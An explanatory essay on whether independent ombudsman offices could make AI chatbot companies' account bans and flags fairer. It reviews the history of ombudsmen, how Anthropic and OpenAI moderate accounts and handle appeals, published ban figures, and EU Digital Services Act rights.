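# Would independent ombudsman offices make AI companies' account bans and flags fairer?

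## What an ombudsman is, and what fairer enforcement would mean

An ombudsman investigates complaints against an institution from outside its line of command, at no charge to the complainant. Sweden's parliament appointed the first parliamentary ombudsman under the constitution of 1809 to oversee judges and civil servants. Other countries copied the office, mostly after 1955, and insurers, banks and telephone companies later set up their own versions. The companies that run AI chatbots, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), now ban millions of accounts a year. They rely largely on classifiers, which are models that score how likely a message, conversation or account is to break a rule. A user who disputes a ban can usually appeal only to the company that imposed it.

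In *Founder Story*, a page on the campaign site No AI Lockout, Amy describes the kind of dispute an ombudsman would receive. Her father paid for Claude Max, a premium subscription, and was in the middle of work when Anthropic closed his account. Anthropic cited "suspicious signals" and a violation of its Usage Policy, but didn't identify a particular rule, act or piece of evidence. He appealed through an online form and sent several emails during the three to four weeks he waited, but never heard from a human. Anthropic then refused the appeal, again without naming the rule. He could no longer open or export his old conversations.

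That is one family's account of its own dispute, and it leaves unclear whether software or a person made the decision. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Anthropic's security team told another user, in Georgia, that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" and that staff had confirmed the finding. The team didn't name a rule either. Because Anthropic didn't tell either user what it thinks he did, neither can show that it made a mistake, and nobody outside the company can confirm that it was right.

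A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that technology companies should set up independent oversight bodies with the power to bind them. An ombudsman, a long-established kind of office, is one option for such oversight.

### Origins and spread

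In 1713 King Charles XII of Sweden, who had been abroad for almost 13 years, created a Supreme Ombudsman to make sure that judges and officials at home obeyed the law. When the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, wrote its new constitution in 1809, it kept the design but elected its own ombudsman, independent of the executive. *The Office was established in 1809*, the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's own history, describes a prosecutor who inspected public authorities, could take officials to court, and encouraged uniform application of the law. Individual grievances were a small part of the job, with only about 8,000 complaints in the office's first hundred years.

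Finland followed in 1919, but for decades hardly anyone else took notice. Gellhorn (1966), in *The Ombudsman in Denmark*, dates the world's interest to 1955, when the law professor Stephan Hurwitz became Denmark's first ombudsman and began to describe the work with enthusiasm. According to *Ombudsmen* (2008), a history by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal office, he wrote and lectured widely in English, and many people credit him with making the idea popular.

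The Danes' reasons for wanting an ombudsman bear closely on account bans. *The Introduction and Development of the Swedish Justitieombudsman in Denmark* (Gammeltoft-Hansen, 2009), written by a later holder of the post, explains them. Crisis laws of the 1930s and post-war rationing had given officials wide powers over daily life. Citizens could appeal, but the appeal bodies belonged to the same administration and could not take a fresh look at a case. Few citizens sued, because litigation was slow and expensive, and the courts could not overrule an official's use of discretion anyway.

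When the Danish office opened, many officials expected it to look at delays, manners and procedure, but most of the people who wrote in wanted a different decision. The Ombudsman agreed to examine the substance of decisions as well. Britain gave a narrower remit to its Parliamentary Commissioner for Administration, who began work in 1967. The Commissioner looks for maladministration, which a minister explained to Parliament as "bias, neglect, inattention, delay, incompetence, ineptitude, perversity, turpitude, arbitrariness". Seneviratne's *Ombudsmen 2000* explains that this excludes appeals against the merits of a discretionary decision. If a user complained about a ban, a reviewer with the Danish remit could ask whether the user broke the rule, while one with the original British remit would ask whether the company had handled the matter properly.

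Businesses took up the idea in the 1980s. Three leading British insurers founded the Insurance Ombudsman Bureau in 1981. No regulator then supervised how insurers treated their customers, according to Summer's *The Financial Ombudsman Service*. Most other insurers chose to join, and the banks set up their own scheme in 1986. Goodwill was only part of the motive. Seneviratne reports that many industries wanted to improve their image and that some acted under threat of legislation. Britain later merged eight such schemes into a single Financial Ombudsman Service.

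Australia went further by making membership compulsory. Its banking ombudsman dates from 1989, and its Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman (TIO), the first of its kind in the world, dates from 1 December 1993. At first, the government made membership a condition of holding a telecoms licence. Today the law requires phone and internet providers to join unless they get an exemption, according to *TIO scheme requirements and exemptions*, a page from ACMA, the Australian telecoms regulator. An ombudsman for AI companies could begin either way, with a few firms volunteering or with a legislature requiring firms to join.

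### Whom each kind serves, and whether it can bind

The title now covers offices with quite different loyalties and powers.

| Kind of office | Whom it serves | Can it bind the institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical ombudsman | The public, in complaints against public bodies; usually answers to parliament and stays neutral between citizen and official | No. It investigates, recommends and publishes reports |
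| Industry ombudsman | The customers and firms of one sector, as a neutral between them; the firms pay for it | Often yes, where the two sides cannot agree |
| Organisational ombudsman | The staff, students or customers of the organisation that employs it, as a neutral inside that organisation | No. It listens, advises and mediates |
| User advocate | The user, whose side it takes | No. It argues the user's case to whoever decides |

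The Danish Ombudsman hears two parties and owes fairness to both. Gammeltoft-Hansen therefore considers the role closer to a judge's and rejects the popular Danish description of the Ombudsman as "the defender of the man in the street". People often mistake an ombudsman for an advocate because the office lacks binding power. A court can order an authority to comply, but the Ombudsman has to argue for a recommendation at length and then press the authority to follow it, which from outside looks like taking the citizen's side. Seneviratne traces the office's authority to its impartiality, because institutions respect findings from someone who does not always find against them. A user advocate gives up that standing to fight for one party. Sweden's Ombudsman for Children is an advocate despite its name. It promotes children's rights in general and has no mandate to give opinions on individual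 cases.

The title "ombudsman" is also a poor guide to independence. In 2000, when Seneviratne was writing, the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of prisons, appointed the British Prisons Ombudsman and received that ombudsman's reports. New Zealand restricts the title by law. Britain did not, so in 1991 a British working party agreed four criteria for deserving it: independence from those under investigation, effectiveness, fairness and public accountability. An AI company in a country without such a restriction could give the title to one of its own employees, so who appoints and pays the holder matters more than the title.

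### Courts, regulators and internal appeals

An ombudsman usually investigates a complaint itself, without formal rules of evidence, whereas a court relies on the evidence and arguments that the two sides present. The loser in court may face a large bill, but a person who complains to an ombudsman needs no lawyer, risks no money and generally keeps the right to sue afterwards. Stuhmcke (2018), in a submission to an Australian government review, explains that the telecoms ombudsman considers the law, good industry practice and what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so it may expect more of a company than its contract requires. A user whose contract lets a company close accounts at will might therefore have a much stronger case before an ombudsman than in court.

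Regulators oversee companies more than they settle disputes. They license companies, write or enforce rules, and punish breaches. The Australian telecoms ombudsman can settle one customer's dispute with a phone company, but it cannot order the industry to reform. It can suggest policy changes to the government and regulators, and it refers companies to the regulator if they refuse to comply with the scheme. Without a regulator to back it, an ombudsman would depend on the companies' consent or on embarrassing them in public.

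Banned users already have a different kind of appeal. Anthropic tells them to fill in a form, and its own Safeguards team may then look further into why the company disabled the account. This review can be quick and draw on everything the company knows, but the reviewer works for the body whose decision is in dispute, a defect the Danes also found in their administrative appeals. Ombudsmen usually come after this stage, which gives the institution a chance to correct its own mistakes first. The Danish office requires complainants to use up their appeals within the administration before it will step in, and the Australian telecoms scheme describes itself as a last resort.

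### Four tests of fairness

The British criteria include fairness, but they apply it to the ombudsman's own conduct. An office can treat everyone who writes to it fairly while the institution it oversees changes little. Whether an AI company's enforcement has become fairer also depends on the company's decisions, and at least four different improvements could count as fairer enforcement.

The plainest meaning of fairer enforcement is fewer wrong decisions. A ban is wrong if the account did not break the rule in question, or if the breach did not merit a ban. Leaving a dangerous account open is also an error, and a lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making it. According to the summary of the complaint in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI's automated system flagged a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated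 it. The next day, a member of the safety team reviewed the account, which held the names of people the man was targeting, and judged the suspension a mistake. A passage from the plaintiff's side on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, adds that OpenAI had at first refused the man's appeal, and that it apologised to him when it restored his access. If these allegations are true, the classifier was right and the human reviewer who overrode it was wrong, so more successful appeals would not necessarily mean more accurate decisions.

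A fair hearing matters separately from a correct result, because people have a claim to one even when the decision is right, and a full hearing can still end in the wrong result. It has four parts: notice of the decision, reasons for it, a chance to answer them and an impartial reviewer. Amy's father received notice only as the ban took effect, and little else. Without a reason, he had nothing to answer in an appeal. A bare reason may not be enough either. In a case from 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report on a run of ChatGPT bans, OpenAI told a subscriber that it suspected a link between the account and another it had closed earlier. The subscriber denied ever having had another account, appealed, and was refused about an hour later. An hour may be enough to check a database, but the subscriber could not tell what anyone had checked.

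Fairness also requires a company to treat like cases alike, which is what the Riksdag wanted when it told its ombudsman to encourage uniform application of the law. The Claude users in Meduza's report lost their accounts after showing Russian passports in an identity check, although several of them were living in countries Anthropic supports. Some holders of Chinese passports passed the same check, although Anthropic supports neither China nor Russia. The company's published policy restricts access by place and does not mention nationality. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, on OpenAI's forum, nextfav complains of being banned the day after using a public discount code, when many others had used the same code and, as far as the poster knew, kept their accounts. These users may differ in ways that only the companies can see. To find out, a reviewer would have to compare their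 files, not just read the file of the person who complained.

The last improvement would be to correct errors for people who never complain, who are the large majority of those banned. Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's own report. Many of the other users presumably had no case, but some may not have known that they could appeal, or may have opened an account somewhere else. The early Swedish ombudsmen reached such people through inspections. A modern office does it through systemic investigation, an inquiry into a practice that affects many people. Stuhmcke argues that the telecoms ombudsman's systemic investigations benefit Australians who have never contacted it, but concedes that the benefit is hard to measure. One can count the ombudsman's policy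 submissions, more than 58 in three and a half years, but it is much harder to say what they changed.

### How the tests come apart

An ombudsman can help everyone who complains and still barely reduce the number of wrongful bans. Suppose a company bans a million accounts in a year, 20,000 of them wrongly, an error rate of 2 per cent. A thousand of the wrongly banned users go to an ombudsman, who hears each case properly and restores every account. The other 19,000 wrongful bans still stand, so the error rate falls only to 1.9 per cent. If the company does not change its classifier or its rules, it will make about 20,000 new mistakes the following year. The office has also created an inequality between wrongly banned users who complained and those who did not.

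An ombudsman could help many more people by looking for common causes in the same thousand cases. Suppose 600 of the bans were caused by one faulty signal, such as a shared internet address. If the complainants are typical of everyone wrongly banned, removing that signal would prevent about 12,000 wrongful bans a year, mostly of people who would never have complained. The ombudsman would need the time and access to trace causes, and the company would have to be willing to act on the findings.

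A company can also improve on one test without an ombudsman and without improving on the others. If it raised the score at which its classifier triggers a ban, it might halve its wrongful bans, but it would also miss more real offenders, and the users it still banned would get no better hearing than before. Similarly, it could apply a rule with complete consistency even though the rule itself is bad.

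The share of cases an ombudsman decides in the user's favor is weak evidence of a company's accuracy, because people choose whether to complain. Those who do may have stronger cases than the average banned user, or just more at stake. To estimate the error rate, a reviewer would have to draw a random sample from all the company's decisions, including bans nobody disputed and flagged accounts the company left open.

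## How AI companies flag, ban and hear appeals

AI companies publish totals from their own enforcement systems rather than random samples, and some publish very little. The totals are hard to interpret without knowing what happens between a user's message and a ban.

### From a message to a flag

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that it has prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation each, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Several can run at once during a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists a similar mix: classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists and reports from other users.

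Both companies also use hash matching, a simpler tool. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. If the hash of an uploaded image matches one in a database of known child sexual abuse images, the upload is almost certainly a copy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material. Hash matches produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for images not yet in any database produced another 2,018. A user can hardly dispute what a matched image shows, only who uploaded it or whether it belongs in the database. With a new image, the user can also dispute the classifier's judgement, so a human check matters more. According to OpenAI's EU report for 2024, a moderator looked at each image the classifiers picked out and decided whether it was illegal before the company reported it.

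AI companies can flag or ban an account for reasons other than what the user typed. Anthropic bans people for opening an account from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service. OpenAI's grounds include sharing an account, getting around access restrictions and failing to complete an identity or age check. Ban notices don't always distinguish between these grounds. Several Claude users complained that they were banned after showing Russian documents. Meduza printed the letter that one of them, in Georgia, received. The letter cited the Usage Policy, which governs what people do with Claude, rather than the separate policy on supported countries.

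### Who looks at the flag

OpenAI has given two slightly different accounts of this step. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess every flagged account or conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or conclude that the user broke the rules. OpenAI's moderation page, updated six days later, says only that its team "may review" flagged content.

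The division of labour was clearer in OpenAI's report for 2024. Staff typically reviewed individual violations, while an automated system counted each account's violations, sent warnings and could cut off repeat offenders. Under a heading about error rates, the company described how it trains and checks its reviewers and cited a 42 per cent improvement in one of its moderation models on an internal test, but it did not say how often it closed accounts by mistake.

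Anthropic told the user in Georgia that its team had confirmed the system's findings. If staff confirm every ban, they cannot spend long on each. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Checking each account for one minute would take 190,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time for six months. At ten minutes each, it would take about 2,000 people.

### Sanctions

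Blocking a single answer is the mildest response. A company can also warn the user, switch off a feature such as sharing conversations, limit the account or close it. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and the user's record when choosing a response. When it bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Some sanctions affect people who broke no rules themselves. Anthropic sometimes pauses a whole organisation's access over unusual activity, which locks out members whose own accounts are in good standing. When it decides whether to warn a developer who builds apps on Claude, it looks at violations across the developer's entire account, so violations by a few of the app's users could lead to a warning for the business.

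### Notice and appeal

OpenAI also says only that it "may notify" a user with details and reasons. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer in Kazakhstan describes a March 2026 deactivation notice that named no policy. The developer appealed and answered all of an AI support agent's questions. Within 24 hours, OpenAI sent a generic refusal and said it would consider no further appeals.

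A Claude user has to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, and the company warns that replies currently take longer than normal. Anthropic lets banned users export their data but may restrict the export depending on the violation, which is possibly what happened to Amy's father. An OpenAI user appeals through a link in the ban email or a web form, and supplies account numbers and any relevant context. If the appeal fails, the user can start an informal dispute with OpenAI and go to arbitration after 60 days, according to OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*.

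These appeals came under strain on 5 June 2026, when OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which reproduces the company's status log, shows that OpenAI announced an investigation at 1.26 pm and had restored access by 7.09 pm, but was still finding more affected users two hours later.

People who appealed at once may have fared worse than those who waited. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, reports receiving an automatic refusal, after which support staff said they could not override or re-review a final decision. The staff acknowledged that this was frustrating, especially for anyone whose appeal had been reviewed before the wider fix. OpenAI later replied on the forum that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. But rvarella, in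 *Account Deactivated*, reports a ban email dated 5 June, the day of the mass suspension, and what looked like an automated refusal. Support recommended a second appeal, which rvarella could not submit, and then confirmed the ban without giving a reason.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was right about these two users, but the episode shows a weakness in reviewing appeals one account at a time. If a fault puts a false mark on an account, a reviewer who checks only for the mark will confirm the mistake. If the company also treats the first appeal decision as final, the mistake stands even after engineers find the fault.

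### Disputes about classifiers

Users can have grievances without losing their accounts. A classifier may block a biologist's question about a virus or a security researcher's request to test some code, or a company may mistake an adult for a child. One blocked answer usually does much less harm than a ban, but blocks can happen every day, and a badly tuned classifier affects everyone who works in the same field. Since there is no account to restore, the company has to adjust the classifier or exempt the user. Otherwise, the same question will be blocked again.

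Sometimes users cannot see the decision. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it silently passed some requests about building advanced AI to a weaker model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document, where researchers found it and complained. The day after the release, Anthropic promised to tell users each time it moved them to the weaker model and to give developers a reason for each refusal. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing systems and partly for national security reasons. The critics won notice for every user, which one person's appeal probably could not have done.

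Anthropic's help page on appeals covers bans, warnings and paused organisations, but not refused answers or moves to a weaker model. A dispute over a classifier can also turn into a ban. OpenAI may deactivate an account if the user doesn't complete a requested age or identity check. Customers in Italy have 60 days to complete the age check before OpenAI disables their accounts.

### Exemptions for verified users

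Companies relax some filters for professionals they have vetted. OpenAI's scheme for security work, now called Daybreak, started as Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved users get what OpenAI calls "reduced refusals". The company weighs an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that approval is not automatic. For individuals, OpenAI also checks the subscription plan and the use of hardware security keys, which are physical devices for logging in. OpenAI limits each approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and requires a separate approval for a tier with access to specialist models.

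Vetting also creates disputes. A security researcher describes one in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another forum post. Anthropic's equivalent scheme had accepted the researcher instantly. The researcher also passed OpenAI's identity check, but the application still failed. OpenAI told the researcher that it could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. Support could not take the matter further.

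Approval doesn't protect an account from a ban either. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, which many users joined, at least two vetted users say they lost their accounts in late June 2026. The user who started the thread had been doing the same security work for weeks or months. OpenAI's staff replied that they were investigating a number of reported bans. OpenAI restored one participant's account and apologized for deactivating it incorrectly, but didn't restore the subscription, which the user had paid for on 7 June and lost access to on 25 June. Others reported refusals within minutes. Approval seems to have relaxed the filters on answers without settling how OpenAI's account-level systems would treat the same work.

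### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals of bans, appeals and reversals for each half-year. The headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests and child-safety reports, but not bans or appeals. OpenAI does publish data on complaints from users in the European Union, as EU law requires. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that those data count warnings as suspensions, so they don't compare easily with Anthropic's numbers. Even less information is available for Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 breaks down government orders for user data by service, with columns for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but none for Gemini.

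Anthropic's series is therefore the best evidence available. The percentages below follow from its rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
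| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Appeals rose nearly as fast, so banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but reversals rose 25-fold. In early 2026, 10.6 per cent of appeals succeeded, compared with a previous high of 4.2 per cent in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

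### What could explain the jump

Anthropic publishes the figures without explaining the jump or splitting the bans by reason. User growth must account for part of it. The number of paying subscribers more than doubled in early 2026, according to an analysis of American card payments in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth*. But that is far short of an eightfold rise, and more users of the same kind would not make each appeal three times as likely to succeed.

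Anthropic may also be enforcing more rules. In August 2025, it described its bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy alone (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). But that wording already accompanied the figures for the second half of 2025, when bans totaled only 1.45 million. The added rules could therefore explain the increase only if Anthropic enforced them much harder in 2026 than in late 2025.

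Another possibility is a purge of fake accounts, which a single operator can open by the thousand. But few such operators would be likely to appeal, so a purge should have lowered the share of bans appealed, and that share hardly changed. A less precise classifier or a lower threshold for banning could explain both the extra bans and the higher success rate of appeals. So could a single faulty signal that led to bans for many innocent users before staff noticed. More generous reviewers would explain the reversals but not the extra bans. The figures look more like a rise in wrongful bans than like growth alone, but several of these causes may have worked together, and only Anthropic has the data to separate them.

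### How many bans were wrong

Anthropic's 42,000 reversals come to 0.37 per cent of its bans in early 2026. If it reversed only wrongful bans, at least that share of its bans was wrongful. But it may have reversed some justified bans, either by mistake or to give offenders a second chance. OpenAI allegedly made that mistake when it gave the accused stalker his account back.

If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as bans with one, the number of wrongful bans would be much larger, at about 1.2 million (10.6 per cent of all 11.4 million bans). But people who appeal, like people who complain to an ombudsman, are not a random sample. Someone who knowingly ran a scam has little reason to appeal, which would make the estimate too high, while an innocent user may not think a free account is worth the trouble, which would make it too low.

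The true figure could also be higher than 1.2 million. Internal reviewers can miss errors, especially when they work from the same data as the classifier. If they wrongly refused many of the 356,000 failed appeals, the true error rate among appealed bans is above 10.6 per cent.

The total also mixes very different decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million of the bans hit fake accounts and none of those was a mistake. All 42,000 reversals would then belong to the other 1.4 million bans, and the minimum error rate for ordinary users' bans would be 3 per cent, about eight times the 0.37 per cent for all bans. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, Anthropic would have to publish separate figures for region, fraud and misuse, and check a random sample of the bans nobody appealed.

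### Why an accurate classifier still flags many innocent users

Even a very good classifier produces many wrong flags when few people break the rules. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 0.5 per cent, or 50,000, belong to violators. Its classifier flags 95 per cent of the violators' accounts and only 0.1 per cent of innocent ones.

- It correctly flags 47,500 violators and misses 2,500.
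- It wrongly flags 9,950 of the 9,950,000 innocent accounts.
- Of the 57,450 flagged accounts, about 17 per cent are innocent.

The company could truthfully say that it flags only one innocent user in a thousand, even though one in six of the users it flags has done nothing wrong. If violators were ten times rarer and the classifier stayed the same, about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. A flag on its own is therefore weakest as evidence of the rarest offences, such as planning a massacre.

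The more messages a person sends, the more likely they are to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, a person who sends 1,000 messages has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, ten times the rate in the example above. This is a good reason to require repeated violations before a ban, as Anthropic does for some bans, but a security researcher who asks similar questions every day may trigger the same error repeatedly.

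Human review can remove most of the wrong flags, but it can also clear accounts that broke the rules. If reviewers in the hypothetical company cleared nine in ten of the innocent accounts flagged, 995 would still be banned, about 2 per cent of all bans. If they also mistakenly cleared one in twenty of the flagged violators, 2,375 violators would keep their accounts, almost as many as the classifier missed.

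### The case for strict enforcement

Some of those missed offenders could do irreversible harm. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. They decided against it, and the company judged that her activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised to the town.

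Survivors and victims' relatives claim that an internal safety team at OpenAI recommended going to the police and that the company's leaders overruled it, according to *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026). They also say that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, a claim OpenAI calls "absolutely false". *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the government of British Columbia has also sued and that no court has tested the allegations.

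The ban appears to have been justified, but she opened a second account, and CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic for internet policy, writes that she went on using ChatGPT through various accounts. The case is therefore a weak argument for banning more people on slighter evidence, but a much stronger one for telling the police sooner and stopping banned users from coming back. Under its published policy, OpenAI now notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed a target, a weapon and a time, and it looks for new accounts that banned users open.

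Child sexual abuse is a more routine reason for strictness. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. Few people would want a company to leave a reported account open while it waited for the user's side. Suspending first and hearing the user afterwards makes sense for dangers like this, provided the hearing comes quickly and someone considers the reply. There is little reason to do the same for a suspected breach of the rules on supported countries, because delaying the suspension by a few days would seldom hurt anyone.

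Stricter enforcement also creates new kinds of mistakes. To keep banned people out, a company has to decide which accounts belong to the same person, and it can get that wrong. The ChatGPT subscriber who denied ever having had another account says OpenAI made this mistake. Leniency is also riskier for a company than strictness. A wrongful ban may lose it one subscription and prompt an angry forum post, whereas OpenAI faces dozens of legal claims and a government lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge. A company that follows its own interests will therefore tend to ban in doubtful cases, and its internal appeal staff work under the same pressure.

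## Which AI disputes an outside body can hear under present law

An outside reviewer would not have a company's reasons to ban users in doubtful cases, but it can act only on complaints within its jurisdiction. Its jurisdiction determines which companies it covers, which of their decisions it can review and who may complain. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *Banned by AI bots* that more than 500 people and businesses took complaints about digital platforms to Australia's telecoms ombudsman in 2023 and 2024. Over 60 per cent of the problems concerned accounts and restricted access, but the ombudsman has no jurisdiction over social media companies.

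Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), people can take certain disputes with online platforms, including some over account bans, to an independent dispute settlement body. Whether a ChatGPT or Claude user can do so depends on what kind of service a chatbot is under the Act, which predates ChatGPT and has no category for chatbots.

### Reasons, an internal complaint and an outside body

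Three articles of the Act matter most to a banned user. Article 17 gives users a right to reasons. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply, at the users' request. A host that suspends or closes an account must explain why, no later than the day the restriction starts. It must state the facts it relied on, any use of automated tools, which rule the user's content breaks and why, and how to challenge the decision. The explanation must be precise enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. The "suspicious signals" that Anthropic cited to Amy's father would probably not meet this standard. A host doesn't have to give reasons to mass spammers or to users whose contact details it lacks.

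Article 20 requires an online platform to let users appeal internally, electronically and free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. The platform must reverse a ban if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to conclude that the content broke no rule, or shows that the user's conduct did not warrant the penalty. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave those decisions entirely to software. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals against account closures. In June 2026, some ChatGPT users reported that their appeals were refused within minutes. If human agents were no longer reviewing appeals by then, OpenAI would have been breaking Article 20 in any case the article covers.

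Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. Users choose among the bodies that handle their type of dispute and, unlike in most ombudsman schemes, can skip the internal appeal. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, though it may refuse if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a highly complex case. Its decision does not bind either side, and the user can go to court at any stage.

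The platform bears most of the cost. If the body decides for the user, the platform pays all the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user does not have to cover the platform's costs unless the body finds that the user clearly acted in bad faith. Users pay the body nothing or a nominal fee, so a platform may have to pay for a case it has won. The body cannot charge the platform more than the body's own costs.

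DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions at five of the bodies, involving more than a dozen platforms.

### What the ChatGPT designation changes

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers users' prompts partly by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since given an average of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the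 six months to 30 September.

The strictest tier of regulation doesn't include a right to outside review for banned users. Articles 20 and 21 bind only "providers of online platforms", and the Act defines a search engine separately. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the designation obliges OpenAI to assess the risks its service poses to society, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties start to apply in January 2027, and none of them lets an individual contest a ban.

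They could still help banned users indirectly. OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and a researcher studying those risks might ask for data on wrongful bans. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function is arguably a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but they leave the question open.

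A company's size matters much less for individual complaints. Article 17 covers hosts of any size, and Articles 20 and 21 exempt only micro and small enterprises. Anthropic calculated that its EU users fell "well below" 45 million in the six months to October 2025. That keeps Claude out of the strictest tier, but it wouldn't excuse Anthropic from giving reasons or dealing with a dispute body if Claude counts as a type of service these articles cover.

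### Is a chatbot a host?

The right to reasons depends on whether a chatbot company hosts its users' information. Philipp Hacker and colleagues, legal scholars, argued in 2023 that such a company is not a host, because the model rather than the user produces the text. They relied on a ruling by the EU's highest court that a company can lose host status if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting what users post.

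In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) reply that the argument should be about the prompts, which users write and OpenAI stores. Few people open ChatGPT to store something, but users expect to return to old conversations, and the service needs earlier messages to interpret later ones. Lorente and Gardhouse regard this as an implied request for storage. They find support in the Act's preamble, which uses the phrase "direct request" for users publishing information but no such strong wording for storage.

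Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that search engines in general are hosts, because they keep queries to personalise results. The Act divides online intermediaries into services that only transmit information, services that cache it temporarily, and hosts. It calls search engines intermediaries but doesn't put them in any of these groups. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, the Commission's designation strengthens a banned ChatGPT user's claim to be given reasons for the ban, because a service that qualifies as a search engine would also be a host. They acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on this.

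Their argument about prompts seems the stronger of the two. It doesn't depend on how search engines are classified, and it fits what users lose in a ban. Amy's father could no longer open his old conversations, which is a loss of stored information in any ordinary sense.

### Is it also a platform?

Under European Union law, a user can take a dispute to a settlement body only if the service is an online platform, meaning a host that also spreads information to the public at the user's request. The law defines "the public" as a potentially unlimited number of people, and its preamble explains that they must be able to access the information without further action by the person who supplied it. A private conversation with a chatbot is clearly not available to the public in this sense.

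Shared conversations come closer, because ChatGPT can create a link that opens a conversation for anyone who has the address. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that these links still fall short, because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where strangers could find them. They add that a gallery or search box might change that conclusion, and that Meta has already begun to show some users' chatbot conversations publicly.

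Custom GPTs are the clearest case. Paying users set up these versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and any registered user can find and open the public ones. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore think that most custom GPTs meet the definition of a platform. OpenAI's report for 2025 fits this view, describing a catalogue that includes a selection chosen by the company and a leaderboard of popular GPTs. The company's moderation page also describes an "Explore feed" that ranks users' published posts partly by likes, though users can keep their content out of it.

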